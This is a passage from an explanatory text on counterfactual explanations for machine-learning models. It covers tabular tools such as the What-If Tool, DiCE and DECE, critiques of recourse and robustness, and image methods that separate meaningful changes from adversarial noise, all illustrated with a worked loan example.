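This matters if someone reads the curve as a description of how the model treats real people of different heights. It didn't mislead the researcher who saw the flat line, because the output of a model that never receives a feature can't depend on that feature, even for impossible people.

One remedy is to average only over people who are about 1.80 metres tall, but they also tend to be heavier, so the curve mixes the effects of height and weight. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that such a curve can show an effect for a feature with no predictive power of its own. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends accumulated local effects instead. For example, this method could take the people between 1.75 and 1.85 metres tall, change each person's height from one end of that interval to the other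 while keeping their weight fixed, and average the change in the prediction. It does the same for every interval and adds up the averages. Each person's height changes only slightly, so the combinations of height and weight stay realistic. A user of the What-If Tool can get some of the same benefit by editing height and weight together.

The nearest-counterfactual switch avoids impossible people because everyone it finds is in the data. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, see this as the main advantage of using real records. A program that generates counterfactuals might recommend that an applicant earn a million dollars. A real record describes a combination of values that has actually occurred, although the applicant may still be unable to match it, for example if the person in the record is ten years younger.

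The drawback is that the data may contain no similar record with the opposite outcome. Keane and Smyth took 20 widely used datasets and compared records from opposite sides of a decision. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features, the most they think a good counterfactual should change. In the two credit datasets, 99.9% of pairs differed in more than four. These figures overstate the problem for the What-If Tool, since they include all pairs and the tool needs only the closest match for each record. Keane and Smyth also counted two numbers as different unless they were exactly equal, though they say good counterfactuals were still rare when they allowed a 1% tolerance.

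A distant neighbour is also harder to interpret. Suppose the nearest approved person to our applicant has an income of 60 and a debt of 15. Both values differ from the applicant's, and the record alone cannot show which difference mattered. *NICE* (2021) presents an algorithm that starts from such a neighbour and copies its values into the original record one at a time until the decision changes. For our applicant, copying only the income changes the decision (z becomes 0.4), but copying only the debt does not (z becomes −0.15). A user can do this by hand in the What-If Tool's editor. However, the new record, with an income of 60 and a debt of 20, combines values from two people, so there is no longer a guarantee that someone like this exists.

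The tool is more likely to find a close neighbour when more records are loaded. *WIT 1.8.0 launched* (Wexler, 2021) announced a version that could handle hundreds of thousands of simple records, ten times as many as before.

### A tool without new releases

The 2021 version seems to have been the last with major new features. In November 2026, the tool's download page on PyPI, *What-If Tool notebook widget*, still listed a minor update, 1.8.1, as the newest release. In November 2022, a Google developer told a user on the official Google Groups forum, *What-If Tool*, that there were no plans to add features like the one requested. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, found no changes to the code between September 2024 and its check in May 2025. People can still download the tool, but Google no longer appears to be developing it.

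Google's suggested replacement is the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), which began as a tool for language models. Google PAIR's *Components and Features*, part of LIT's documentation, says LIT can replace the What-If Tool for tabular data and is easier to extend. LIT also has a record editor and partial dependence plots, and it can average a plot over any group of records the user selects, whereas the What-If Tool could only use one record or all of them. But LIT's development has also slowed. Its newest version, Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), came out in December 2024, almost two years ago.

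## Searching for the smallest change that flips a decision: DECE

The What-If Tool can only find a counterfactual among the records someone has loaded. An algorithm can instead build one, by starting from a person's record and adjusting its values until the model's answer changes. DECE, a visual tool from 2020, does this with a descendant of a formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. For a model f, a record x and a wanted output y′, the algorithm looks for the new record x′ with the lowest value of

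λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared difference penalizes outputs far from the target, and the distance d penalizes changes to the original record. The weight λ sets how much the first penalty counts relative to the second. The algorithm starts with a small λ, finds the x′ with the lowest total penalty, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target.

The search for each λ works much like training, except that it changes the record and keeps the weights fixed. At each step the program computes the gradient, which is the slope of the total with respect to each value in the record, and shifts the values slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

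### The search on the loan model

The refused applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 20, needs the probability to rise from 0.40 to 0.5. Suppose the typical deviation across all applicants is 10 for income and 5 for debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest starting with a distance that divides each change by its typical deviation and adds the results. Raising the income to 50 then gives a distance of 1, and lowering the debt to 12 gives 1.6.

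| λ | Best income | Best debt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 0.401 |
| 100 | 44.9 | 20 | 0.450 |
| 1,000 | 49.5 | 20 | 0.495 |
| 10,000 | 49.95 | 20 | 0.4995 |

At λ = 10, the best choice is to change nothing, because the penalty for the miss is only about 0.1, too small to justify moving. At λ = 1,000, the penalty for staying put would be almost 10, so the search moves nearly to an income of 50. It never quite reaches 50, so a program has to accept a small miss or aim slightly past the threshold.

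The debt stays at 20 throughout because changing income raises z by 0.4 per unit of distance, while changing debt raises it by only 0.25. With squared distances, the nearest answer would change both, to an income of 47.2 and a debt of 17.8. Wachter and colleagues prefer unsquared distances because an explanation that changes fewer things is easier to follow.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. They asked what changes would give each of five students an average predicted score. For the three white students, only the exam score changed. For the two Black students, the counterfactuals also changed race to white, which shows that the network's prediction depends on race. The white students' counterfactuals leave race out even though they come from the same network,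 so Wachter and colleagues warn that a feature's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

### DiCE: several answers at once

In a deep network, the search can get stuck where every small step makes the total worse, even though a better answer exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random records and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternatives, but nothing prevents them from being nearly identical.

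Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for a whole set of counterfactuals together. Their method, DiCE, minimises

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × diversity

The minus sign rewards counterfactuals that differ from one another. To measure diversity, DiCE gives two counterfactuals at distance D from each other a similarity of 1/(1 + D). It puts the similarities of all pairs in a matrix and takes the determinant, which is zero if any two counterfactuals are identical. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity.

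The applicant's two routes to approval, an income of 50 or a debt of 12, have a diversity of 0.81 (DiCE averages the distance over the features instead of summing it). Incomes of 50 and 51 with the same debt have a diversity of only 0.09, since the second option gives the applicant hardly any new choice.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about income, loans, credit risk and bail. Even when they requested ten counterfactuals per person, nearly all were distinct and reversed the prediction. As the number requested rose, methods without a diversity term produced more duplicates and more counterfactuals that failed to reverse the prediction. On the bail data, those methods never found more than six for anyone. The tradeoff was that DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original record.

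The income data included a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education and a service job. The model predicted that she earned less than $50,000 a year. DiCE's first counterfactual gave her a master's degree and a marriage, but also changed her age to 65 and her sex to male. Another made her a self-employed 34-year-old with a doctorate. The model would predict a higher income in both cases, but neither set of changes is a practical plan for her.

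### DECE: adding a person's own limits

*DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) adds a visual interface to this kind of search so that people can rule out suggested changes they can't use. The tool works on tabular data and models that choose between two outcomes. It needs gradients, so it can explain a neural network but not a decision tree.

DECE starts with a loss like DiCE's, but measures diversity by adding up the distances between the counterfactuals. Cheng and colleagues only require the prediction to flip, so the penalty for failing to flip it drops to zero once the probability crosses 0.5. DECE then picks the features that changed most in each counterfactual, up to a maximum the user sets, and repeats the search, changing only those features. Finally, it rounds the values to valid ones, such as a whole number of pregnancies. If rounding undoes the flip, DECE adjusts the feature with the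 steepest gradient and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

A user can lock a feature or limit its range. DECE locks a feature by setting its gradient to zero, so no step can change the feature's value. To enforce a range, it runs the search for a few steps and then moves any value outside the range back inside. If our applicant locks income, the answer is a debt of 12. If the applicant also sets a minimum debt of 15, no answer exists.

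The instance view shows one person, with a row for each feature containing a slider for the person's value and a histogram of everyone else's. The user sets the limits and presses "search". Each counterfactual then appears as a line through all the rows, with failed attempts in grey.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the view with an invented computer science student, Vincent, who wants to get into a master's programme. He has an average grade of 8.2 and scores of 310 on the GRE (a general entrance exam) and 96 on the TOEFL (an English test). A neural network trained on a graduate admissions dataset predicts that he will be rejected.

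Vincent locks the rating of his university, which he can't change, and asks for 15 counterfactuals. More than half need a GRE score above 320 or a TOEFL score above 108, which he thinks are out of reach. Since he has finished most of his courses, he also locks his average grade. He then caps the GRE score at 320 and the TOEFL score at 100 and searches again. A few counterfactuals remain, all with a GRE score above 315 and a stronger recommendation letter. Vincent chooses one with a GRE score of 317, a TOEFL score of 100 and a stronger letter.

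With the limits, Vincent got a plan instead of a list of mostly useless answers, which is a good reason to let users set them. But the plan depends on someone else writing a stronger letter, and the tool has no information about how he could get one. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that 315 might be a minimum GRE score. A handful of answers from one search is only weak evidence for that, because the search may have missed others.

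### Testing a rule on a group

DECE's table view uses counterfactuals to test general rules about a model. The user defines a group by setting ranges, such as patients under 40 with a glucose level below 100, and guesses that the model predicts "healthy" for everyone in it. DECE then searches for counterfactuals for the group's patients that have a different prediction, letting one feature vary freely while the others stay within the group's ranges. It repeats this for every feature. If a counterfactual falls inside all the ranges, the rule is wrong.

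Each row of the table is a group of patients, and each column is a feature. Each cell has a histogram of the patients' original values and, below it, a histogram of the counterfactuals' values. Bands link the two to show how far the values had to move. Grey bars show the number of patients for whom the search found no counterfactual. A small curve underneath peaks where a new limit would best separate the two predictions, and the user can drag the edge of the range to that point.

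In another scenario, Emma, an invented medical student, tests the rule about young patients with low glucose. The data covers 768 women of Pima heritage, and a neural network predicts who will develop diabetes within five years. The network predicts "healthy" for all 167 patients in Emma's group, so the data contains no exceptions. The search still finds hypothetical exceptions, mostly with a high body mass index or a high score for family history of diabetes.

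Emma adds limits on both. The remaining exceptions have unusually many pregnancies, so she sets a maximum of six. The next exceptions have a blood pressure of zero, which probably means no one recorded it, so she sets a minimum of 40. The search then finds no exceptions within the ranges, which now cover 86 patients.

This is an advantage over checking a rule against existing records, since all 167 records agreed with a rule that turned out to be wrong. Cheng and colleagues call the final rule fully supported, which goes a bit far because a gradient search can miss an exception. The scenario's ending is weaker. Emma notices that the search keeps lowering blood pressure, reads that diabetic nerve damage can cause low blood pressure, and concludes that she has learned something about the disease. But the network predicts future diabetes, and this nerve damage is a consequence of having it.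 The tool showed her a pattern in the network, and her medical explanation is an untested guess.

In a third scenario, a developer compares a credit model's predictions for fairly wealthy men and women who want to buy a car. The model rates all 56 men and 29 of the 30 women as good risks. In the counterfactuals, the men's rating turns bad only when the loan exceeds 10,000 German marks, but the women's can turn bad with a loan below 6,000. The predictions alone would not have shown this difference, because they don't include how close each person is to the threshold for a bad rating.

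### Evaluation, and two related tools

These scenarios are demonstrations by the people who built the tool. The only outside evidence comes from interviews with three medical students, who had a 30-minute introduction and then used DECE on the diabetes data for 20 minutes. Two found it easy to use, while the third misread the lines that represent individual patients. Two doubted that patients should use it alone, though they would use it themselves to help patients. They also asked for a way to mark a test as not done and for the normal range of each measurement to be shown. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether DECE helped anyone understand a model or make a better decision, and left that to future studies.

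*ViCE* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2020) had presented a simpler tool a few months earlier. The tool divides each feature's values into ten bins. It tries moving each unlocked feature up or down one bin, keeps the move that changes the prediction most, and repeats until the decision flips. The search fails if this would take changes to more than five features or a move of more than five bins. The method uses only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on models without gradients. Because it always takes the best next move, it can miss a smaller combination of changes.

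In the ViCE paper's example, the model gave a home-credit applicant a 29% chance of approval. The changes ViCE first suggested to flip the decision included a longer time since the last missed payment. After the user locked the features that only time can change, ViCE found no set of changes that would work, which suggests that the applicant can do little except wait.

ViCE shows one counterfactual for one person. Its successor, *AdViCE* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2021), is for developers and draws the counterfactuals of two groups side by side as arrows between bins. Hovering over an arrow highlights every other change that belongs to the same counterfactual. The paper contrasts this with DECE's table, which summarises a group one feature at a time and so can hide changes that only work together. However, AdViCE users can't restrict the search as they go. Gomez and colleagues noticed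 this limitation when almost every counterfactual in their credit example changed the average age of the applicant's accounts. Neither the ViCE paper nor the AdViCE paper reports a user study.

### Who chooses the answer

These tools have to pick a few counterfactuals from many correct ones. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that this choice gives power to whoever makes it. For example, a lender that offers loans at several interest rates could tell a refused applicant how to qualify for its most profitable loan. The applicant might never learn that a different change would qualify them for a cheaper one.

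Even an honest lender has to choose a distance measure. Barocas and colleagues object that scaling features by the spread of the data ignores how much money, time or effort each change would take for the applicant. That amount also differs from person to person.

DiCE offers several counterfactuals, and DECE lets the person set the limits. Both approaches help, but Barocas and colleagues point out that each extra counterfactual reveals more of the model, so companies that want to keep it secret are unlikely to allow much exploring. In the extreme case of the loan neuron, whose threshold is a straight line, two counterfactuals are enough to work out the whole decision rule.

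Limits can also hide what an auditor needs to see. Locking gender makes sense for someone who wants advice, since changing it isn't a realistic option. But if the developer in the credit scenario had locked it, the counterfactuals that changed men to women would not have appeared. Barocas and colleagues worry that explanations built around the easiest change could conceal a decision that depended mainly on race, and leave applicants believing the outcome was under their control. They want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client.

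### Answers without data behind them

Emma's patients with no blood pressure show that a search can also end at an off-distribution input, where the model's prediction may be an accident of training. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) propose a test for this in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They call a counterfactual justified if one can gradually change it into a training example that the model predicts correctly, without the prediction changing on the way. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that contains no such example.

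To look for pockets, they generated many random points around each test case and linked neighbouring points with the same prediction into chains. Between 29% and 81% of cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the dataset and model. The 81% came from data on reoffending, where on average about 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

Existing search methods avoided the pockets more often than one would expect from these figures. Laugel and colleagues ran three of them on the cases at greatest risk. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the answers were justified. The lowest share, 63%, came from a small dataset about iris flowers. They tested random forests (collections of decision trees) and one support vector machine, so the results may not apply to deep networks.

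Being justified is also a fairly weak requirement. The loan neuron has no isolated pockets, so every approved application meets it, even one with a negative debt. Cheng and colleagues' range limits can exclude impossible values if the user knows which values are possible. Laugel and colleagues recommend using the training examples themselves when available, much as the What-If Tool uses its loaded records. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead changes how the model is trained, with an objective meant to make its counterfactuals plausible and possible to act on.

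### A changed value is not an action

ViCE's main example is a patient whom a model classifies as at risk of diabetes. In the counterfactual, slightly higher blood pressure and skin thickness change the prediction. Gomez and colleagues present this as useful information. It does describe the model, but it would be absurd as advice, because raising a person's blood pressure doesn't protect against diabetes.

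The advice can fail even when the change is sensible. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and time in the current job. An applicant who learns that a higher income would be enough may find a better-paid job, but this resets their time in the job to zero, and the lender refuses again. Another applicant waits and gets a smaller raise than the explanation specified, but has now been in the job longer and gets the loan. The explanation named only income, so neither applicant knew that time in the job mattered.

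Such problems seem to be common. On income data, almost 80% of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the person's education, and more than a third of those were infeasible, mostly because the person gained a degree without getting older. Mothilal and colleagues let users state rules, such as that more education requires a higher age, and discard the counterfactuals that break them.

A fuller solution uses a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others and on outside factors. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) credits Karimi and colleagues with this approach, which searches for an action instead of a changed record. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the formal definitions. The algorithm changes one variable and uses the equations to calculate what else would change before querying the predictive model.

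Suppose our applicant would use £400 of every extra £1,000 of income to pay off debt. An income of 46.7 would then bring the debt down to 17.3, and the lender would approve. The ordinary counterfactual requires an income of 50 because it leaves the debt unchanged.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because they thought an accurate one would be extremely difficult to build and explain to the public. They also thought people could use a counterfactual without one, for example to check their records for errors. That seems right for checking a decision, but not for advice on what to do next. The difficulty they described also remains. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models how an action changes both a person's features and the real outcome, such as whether they repay a loan, but it assumes the causal model is already known and leaves uncertainty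 about it to future work.

### When the model changes

The lender may retrain its model while the applicant is still following the advice. Barocas and colleagues note that one reason to retrain is that borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. The smallest change is especially likely to fail after retraining because it only just reaches the threshold. Suppose our applicant raises their income to 50, but retraining has changed the constant in the lender's formula from −1 to −1.1. The probability is now 0.475, and the lender refuses again. An income of 52.5 would have been enough under both versions of the formula.

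Robust methods look for counterfactuals with this kind of safety margin. For example, *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a collection of plausible models and requires the average probability they assign to the desired outcome to reach a minimum set by the user. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes several other approaches, including sets of recommended actions with a guaranteed probability of still working after the model is retrained, and regions of valid counterfactuals instead of single points.

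How well these methods work depends heavily on how the model changes. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compares six robust methods and two standard ones on neural networks for four datasets, under eight kinds of change, and finds that the ranking of the methods differs from one kind to another. Some methods guarantee that a counterfactual will survive any change to the model's weights up to a certain size, but this guarantee is of little use in predicting whether it will survive retraining. The paper also warns against reading a robustness score by itself, because a method can look reliable if it gives answers only in easy cases or if it recommends very large changes to everyone.

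According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues suggested that the law could treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the stated changes gets the loan even if the model is different by then. This would protect applicants without requiring more of them than the explanation said, but the lender would have to approve some people whom its new model classifies as too risky. DECE offers neither a promise nor a safety margin. Vincent's GRE score of 317 is enough for the network he downloaded, but he would have to run the search again if the university used a newer one.

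## Counterfactual images and the difference from adversarial noise

DECE searches records with perhaps a dozen values, each of which means something to the user. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and the same kind of search usually produces an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but changes the network's output. This meets the definition of a counterfactual because it is close to the original and changes the output, but it doesn't explain anything to viewers because they can't see what changed.

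For example, suppose a single neuron reads a greyscale photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Turning one pixel from black to white moves z by only 0.01. Changing all 50,176 pixels by one grey level (1/255), each in the direction that raises z, raises z by almost 2. If z was −1, the probability goes from 0.27 to about 0.72. The change to the whole picture is also smaller by the L2 norm, at 0.88 against 1 for the single pixel. A search for the nearest picture with a different answer will therefore make small changes to all the pixels.

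In 2017, Wachter and colleagues described the output of DeepFool, a program that looks for the smallest change that alters an image's class, as "a counterfactual by a different name". They suspected that such pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that coming from a "possible world" matters at least as much as being close to the original. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) formally defines the search for a counterfactual and the search for an adversarial example in the same way, as finding an input as close as possible to the original that the network puts in another class. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021), Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues worked out conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and upper limits on how far apart their answers can be.

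Besides satisfying the formula, a useful counterfactual image must show a change that a person can see. It should also look like a real picture, and the change should involve something the classifier generally relies on. These aims can conflict. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) consider a face that a classifier rates as almost equally likely to be smiling or serious. The smallest change that flips the answer would be a faint one spread over many unrelated pixels, but they would rather change the mouth decisively and leave everything else alone. They also prefer an ugly picture to a beautiful one if only the ugly one correctly shows what the classifier uses.

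### Searching through an image generator

Most methods get their realism from a generative model, a second network trained to produce pictures like those in a dataset. One common type has a decoder that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The search then works as follows:

1. Find the code for the original photograph. Some models have an encoder that computes it. For others, a program searches for the code whose decoded picture matches the photograph best.
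2. Decode the code and run the classifier on the picture.
3. Adjust the code slightly, as DECE adjusts a record, and repeat until the answer changes.
4. Decode the final code and show the picture.

A decoder trained on faces turns a small change in the latent code into a wider mouth or darker hair, and is unlikely to produce faint noise.

Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. To edit a photograph, a program adds noise to it, then steers the result while removing the noise. *FiRe* (2026) credits a method called DiME with introducing this approach to counterfactuals, using the classifier's gradients for the target class to steer. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) presents ACE, which passes an adversarial attack through a diffusion model to filter out fine noise and leave changes that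 a person can recognise.

A generator makes adversarial noise less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator with a penalty for differing from the original picture. The generator learned to reproduce the original with imperceptible noise that changed the class, so they replaced the penalty with one that also compares each generated picture with real examples of the target class.

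### LeapFactual: going past the classifier's boundary

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. An ordinary search stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, but the classifier's boundary between two classes rarely matches the true one, so a handwritten 8 altered until a network classifies it as a 6 may still not look like a 6.

LeapFactual encodes the picture and then moves its code with a flow, a network trained to carry points gradually from random noise to the codes of a chosen class. Each "leap" starts with a lift, which runs the flow backwards with the current label to remove what makes the digit an 8 while leaving features such as the slant of the handwriting. The landing then runs the flow forwards with the label 6 to add what makes a digit a 6. A full leap would replace all the class information at once, so LeapFactual takes a small fraction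 of a leap, checks the classifier's prediction, and repeats until the prediction changes.

An optional second stage continues beyond the boundary by using a slightly larger step size for landing than for lifting. For pictures of galaxies, the step sizes were 1.025 for landing and 1 for lifting. Cao and colleagues call the results of this stage reliable counterfactuals.

The first test of the method used handwritten digits and a simple classifier that was right 96.58% of the time. The table compares the method with a search through latent codes and with a generator that takes the desired class as an input. The last column gives the average change in the digit's area, as a share of its original area.

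| Method | Classified as the target digit | Change in area |
|---|---|---|
| Search through latent codes | 82.8% | 25% |
| Generator with a class input | 94.2% | 26% |
| LeapFactual | 98.7% | 17% |
| LeapFactual with second stage | 99.1% | 23% |

The galaxy experiment tested whether the second stage brings a picture closer to the true class. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on a fifth of a ten-class dataset, made counterfactuals for those pictures, and added them to the training data with their target classes as labels. Adding all the ordinary counterfactuals lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while adding all the reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. A classifier trained on the complete set of real pictures reached 85.3%.

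So the reliable counterfactuals were better examples of their class, but they seem less suitable for explaining a single decision. The classifier's prediction has already changed before the second stage starts, so the later changes show what the target class looks like but were not needed to flip the decision. The larger change in area, 23% against 17%, is consistent with this.

LeapFactual needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients, so people could in principle take the classifier's place. Cao and colleagues simulated this by using CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, to label 1,024 generated faces as "smiling face" or "face". Five leaps changed the label of 70.6% of the faces, and 20 leaps changed 99.3%. The extra leaps altered the faces only slightly more. Their distance from the originals on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people, rose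 from 0.149 to 0.180, while two random faces are 0.555 apart.

### SCE: smoothing, restoring and locking

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue that even a search restricted to realistic pictures can find adversarial examples. A classifier's output has many small bumps and dips, and a search can cross the boundary at one of them without changing anything the classifier generally relies on. Their smooth counterfactual explorer, SCE, uses a diffusion model like ACE's, but it also trains a student network to imitate the classifier on blended and altered pictures. This training makes the student's output vary more gradually, and the search follows the student's gradient. When the search can stop still depends on the original classifier.

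To limit the change to a few places, SCE resets parts of the picture to their original pixels after every step. It also blocks changes it has already used, so the next counterfactual has to be different. In the paper's illustration, a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. The first counterfactual removes the bow tie, so the second has to keep it and removes the hat.

Bender and colleagues test for adversarial noise by training a second student from different random starting weights. If a change works only because of the original classifier's exact weights, it is unlikely to flip the second student's prediction too. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of pictures whose class the method flipped, and the second is the percentage of those flips that also occurred in the second student. All the classifiers are ResNet-18s, which are smaller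 versions of ResNet-50.

| Task | DiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 100 / 91 | 99 / 98 | 81 / 93 |
| Blond or not | 92 / 64 | 51 / 80 | 91 / 98 |
| Smiling, with a planted copyright tag | 89 / 12 | 34 / 56 | 94 / 100 |
| Bright or dark square | 32 / 28 | 3 / 100 | 100 / 96 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue | 93 / 45 | 57 / 29 | 53 / 100 |

ACE did best on ordinary smiles and less well on the other tasks. DiME flipped 89% of the faces in the copyright-tag task, but few of those flips carried over, so most were probably adversarial. Removing parts of SCE showed that its generator matters but isn't enough on its own. On the square task, SCE flipped only 48.5% of the pictures without the diffusion model, and 41.4% of those flips carried over. Without smoothing, it flipped just 2%.

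Each of the last three tasks has a known flaw, so it is possible to check whether a counterfactual reveals it. In the copyright-tag task, a small mark in the bottom right corner of the training pictures correlates with smiling. In the square task, the background's brightness correlates with the square's. In the tissue task, every tumour sample comes from one hospital and every healthy sample from another. A classifier can do well on such data by using the mark, the background or the hospital's imaging style.

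Bender and colleagues then simulated a user who repairs the classifier. A program with access to the correct labels checks each counterfactual and corrects its label, and the classifier trains on the corrected pictures. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that this training removes, measured on test pictures without the planted correlation. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the gain is 50%. On the copyright-tag task, SCE had a gain of 69.6%, compared with 37.8% for ACE and 3.0% for DiME. On the square task, its gain was 93.4%, and no other method exceeded 10%. On the tissue task, its gain was 22.0%, compared with 16.3% for FastDiME, a faster version of DiME.

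Locking also revealed a flaw that nobody had introduced deliberately. SCE could change the classifier's prediction from "blond" to "not blond" by darkening the hair, but also by altering features that make a face look male or female. This suggests that the classifier had learned to associate hair colour with sex from its training photographs.

### DiDAE: one direction at a time

Later work by some of the same researchers casts doubt on the second-network test. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, point out that some adversarial patterns fool many networks. Such a pattern would pass the test without meaning anything to a person. They think some of SCE's changes to faces, which include masks and odd textures, are patterns like this. They trust gain more, because the repaired classifier learns nothing from a meaningless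 pattern.

DiDAE works with visual foundation models such as CLIP, which are large networks trained on broad collections of pictures and reused for many tasks. It leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains a diffusion model to turn the foundation model's internal representation of a picture back into the picture. It also needs a dictionary that divides the representation into separate directions. These directions can come from labelled attributes such as hair colour, or from a sparse autoencoder, another network that rewrites the representation as a combination of a few components that people can often name.

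To make a counterfactual, DiDAE moves one component to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real pictures, then decodes the result. To explain a particular classifier, it first fits a linear formula that approximates the classifier's score from the representation. Suppose the score is 2, the decision boundary is at 0, and moving one unit along a direction lowers the score by 0.5. The edit must then move at least 4 units. If the range found in real pictures leaves room for only 3, changing this direction alone can't flip the classifier's answer.

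DiDAE is fast because it doesn't search step by step. On the square task it produced 47.8 counterfactuals per second, while SCE needed almost a minute for each. On tissue samples DiDAE took about three seconds. Its gain was higher than SCE's for blond hair (35.5% against 23.4%) and tissue (35.0% against 22.2%), but lower for squares (77.0% against 90.6%). However, its tissue result varied by about ten points between runs.

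Moving along one direction also makes the result easier to interpret. In the hair data, blond hair often occurs with being female and wearing heavy makeup, so a method that moves straight towards the other class tends to change all three together. Bender and colleagues say LeapFactual has this limitation, but they didn't run it and instead compared against an older method of the same general type.

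### When the change comes from the generator

The main objection to all these methods is that they explain one opaque network with another. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that a change in the picture may reflect the classifier's boundary, what the generator has learned about how pictures look, or an accident of the search. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, for example, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) moved a face along a direction that a program had learned from labelled examples of makeup. This changed the makeup, but also the shape of the face and its expression. If a smile classifier's score rises along this direction, the viewer can't tell whether the classifier responded to the makeup or the expression.

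Running the classifier on the generated image can confirm that its prediction flips, but crediting the flip to one feature is doubtful when the generator changed several. The generator could also fail to draw a feature that the classifier wrongly relies on, and the images would then never reveal that flaw.

Planted flaws partly test for this. Bender, Kunz and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats on photographs they had selected so that a jet of water revealed the class. DiDAE then ranked the directions in a public dictionary of 6,144 components. An edit counted only if it changed the real classifier's prediction on the decoded picture and if, according to the foundation model, the intended component had moved. The water jet ranked first. Of 444 edits that should have flipped the prediction under the linear formula, 109 flipped the real classifier's prediction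 and 92 passed both checks. A component with the automatic label "hertfordshire" had 309 promising edits, but only four passed.

These checks remove many false leads, but they don't confirm that everything else in the picture stayed the same. A generator trained on ordinary photographs may itself associate fireboats with water jets. A stricter test would run the same generator on a second classifier without the flaw. If water jets still appeared as often, they would have to come from the generator.

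The difficulty is clearer in a case without a planted flaw. DiDAE found that a classifier of freight and passenger cars relied on "tracks", a shortcut that Bender and colleagues believe nobody had reported. But the edited pictures often showed an empty railway line with no car left. The classifier did label these scenes "freight car", which is a striking failure, but it is less certain that rails beside an intact car would have had the same effect. Training on the edited pictures raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, but the original classifier had made only two errors on the 45 test pictures with tracks, so the gain is weak support for the finding.

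Kelly and colleagues avoid the problem by not using a generator. For a brain scan classified as healthy, their program finds the most similar scan classified as having a tumour. An earlier search has found a minimal set of pixels in that scan on which the tumour label depends. The program shifts the brightness of a small rectangle in the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels, enlarging the rectangle if necessary, until the label changes. The new brightness values therefore come from evidence the classifier has used before.

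On 560 brain images, this flipped the label in 85% of cases while staying within an LPIPS distance of 0.25. A generator from earlier work also flipped most of the labels, but its images differed greatly from the originals and closely resembled one another. It had apparently learned to make nearly the same picture from every scan, which is good evidence that the objection matters in practice.

Comparing methods by how small a change they need is risky, since adversarial noise would do extremely well. Kelly and colleagues don't require the altered area to look like a tumour. If a harmless-looking patch changes the diagnosis, they regard this as a flaw in the classifier worth exposing. That is reasonable for someone auditing a classifier, but a doctor may find the patch as hard to interpret as noise. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether doctors find the images useful.

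Chowdhury and colleagues keep a generator but use the classifier to determine the path. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the boundary between two classes as a mirror in the space of the classifier's activations and reflects the picture's activations in it. For the refused loan applicant, with z at −0.4, the reflection would be at 0.4, and the probability would go from 0.40 to 0.60. The generator then draws images for points along the path, though it can still add details of its own.

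Some methods deliberately weaken the link between the generated image and the classifier. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) holds spurious factors fixed, such as a background that often appears with the class, though it acknowledges that the classifier may rely on them. This could produce tidier pictures, but it would hide the copyright tag. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) generates pictures without a classifier, by swapping the features that distinguish two datasets, such as scans of patients and of healthy people. These images may help a doctor understand the disease, but they can't show what a particular classifier has learned.

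### Interfaces and still pictures

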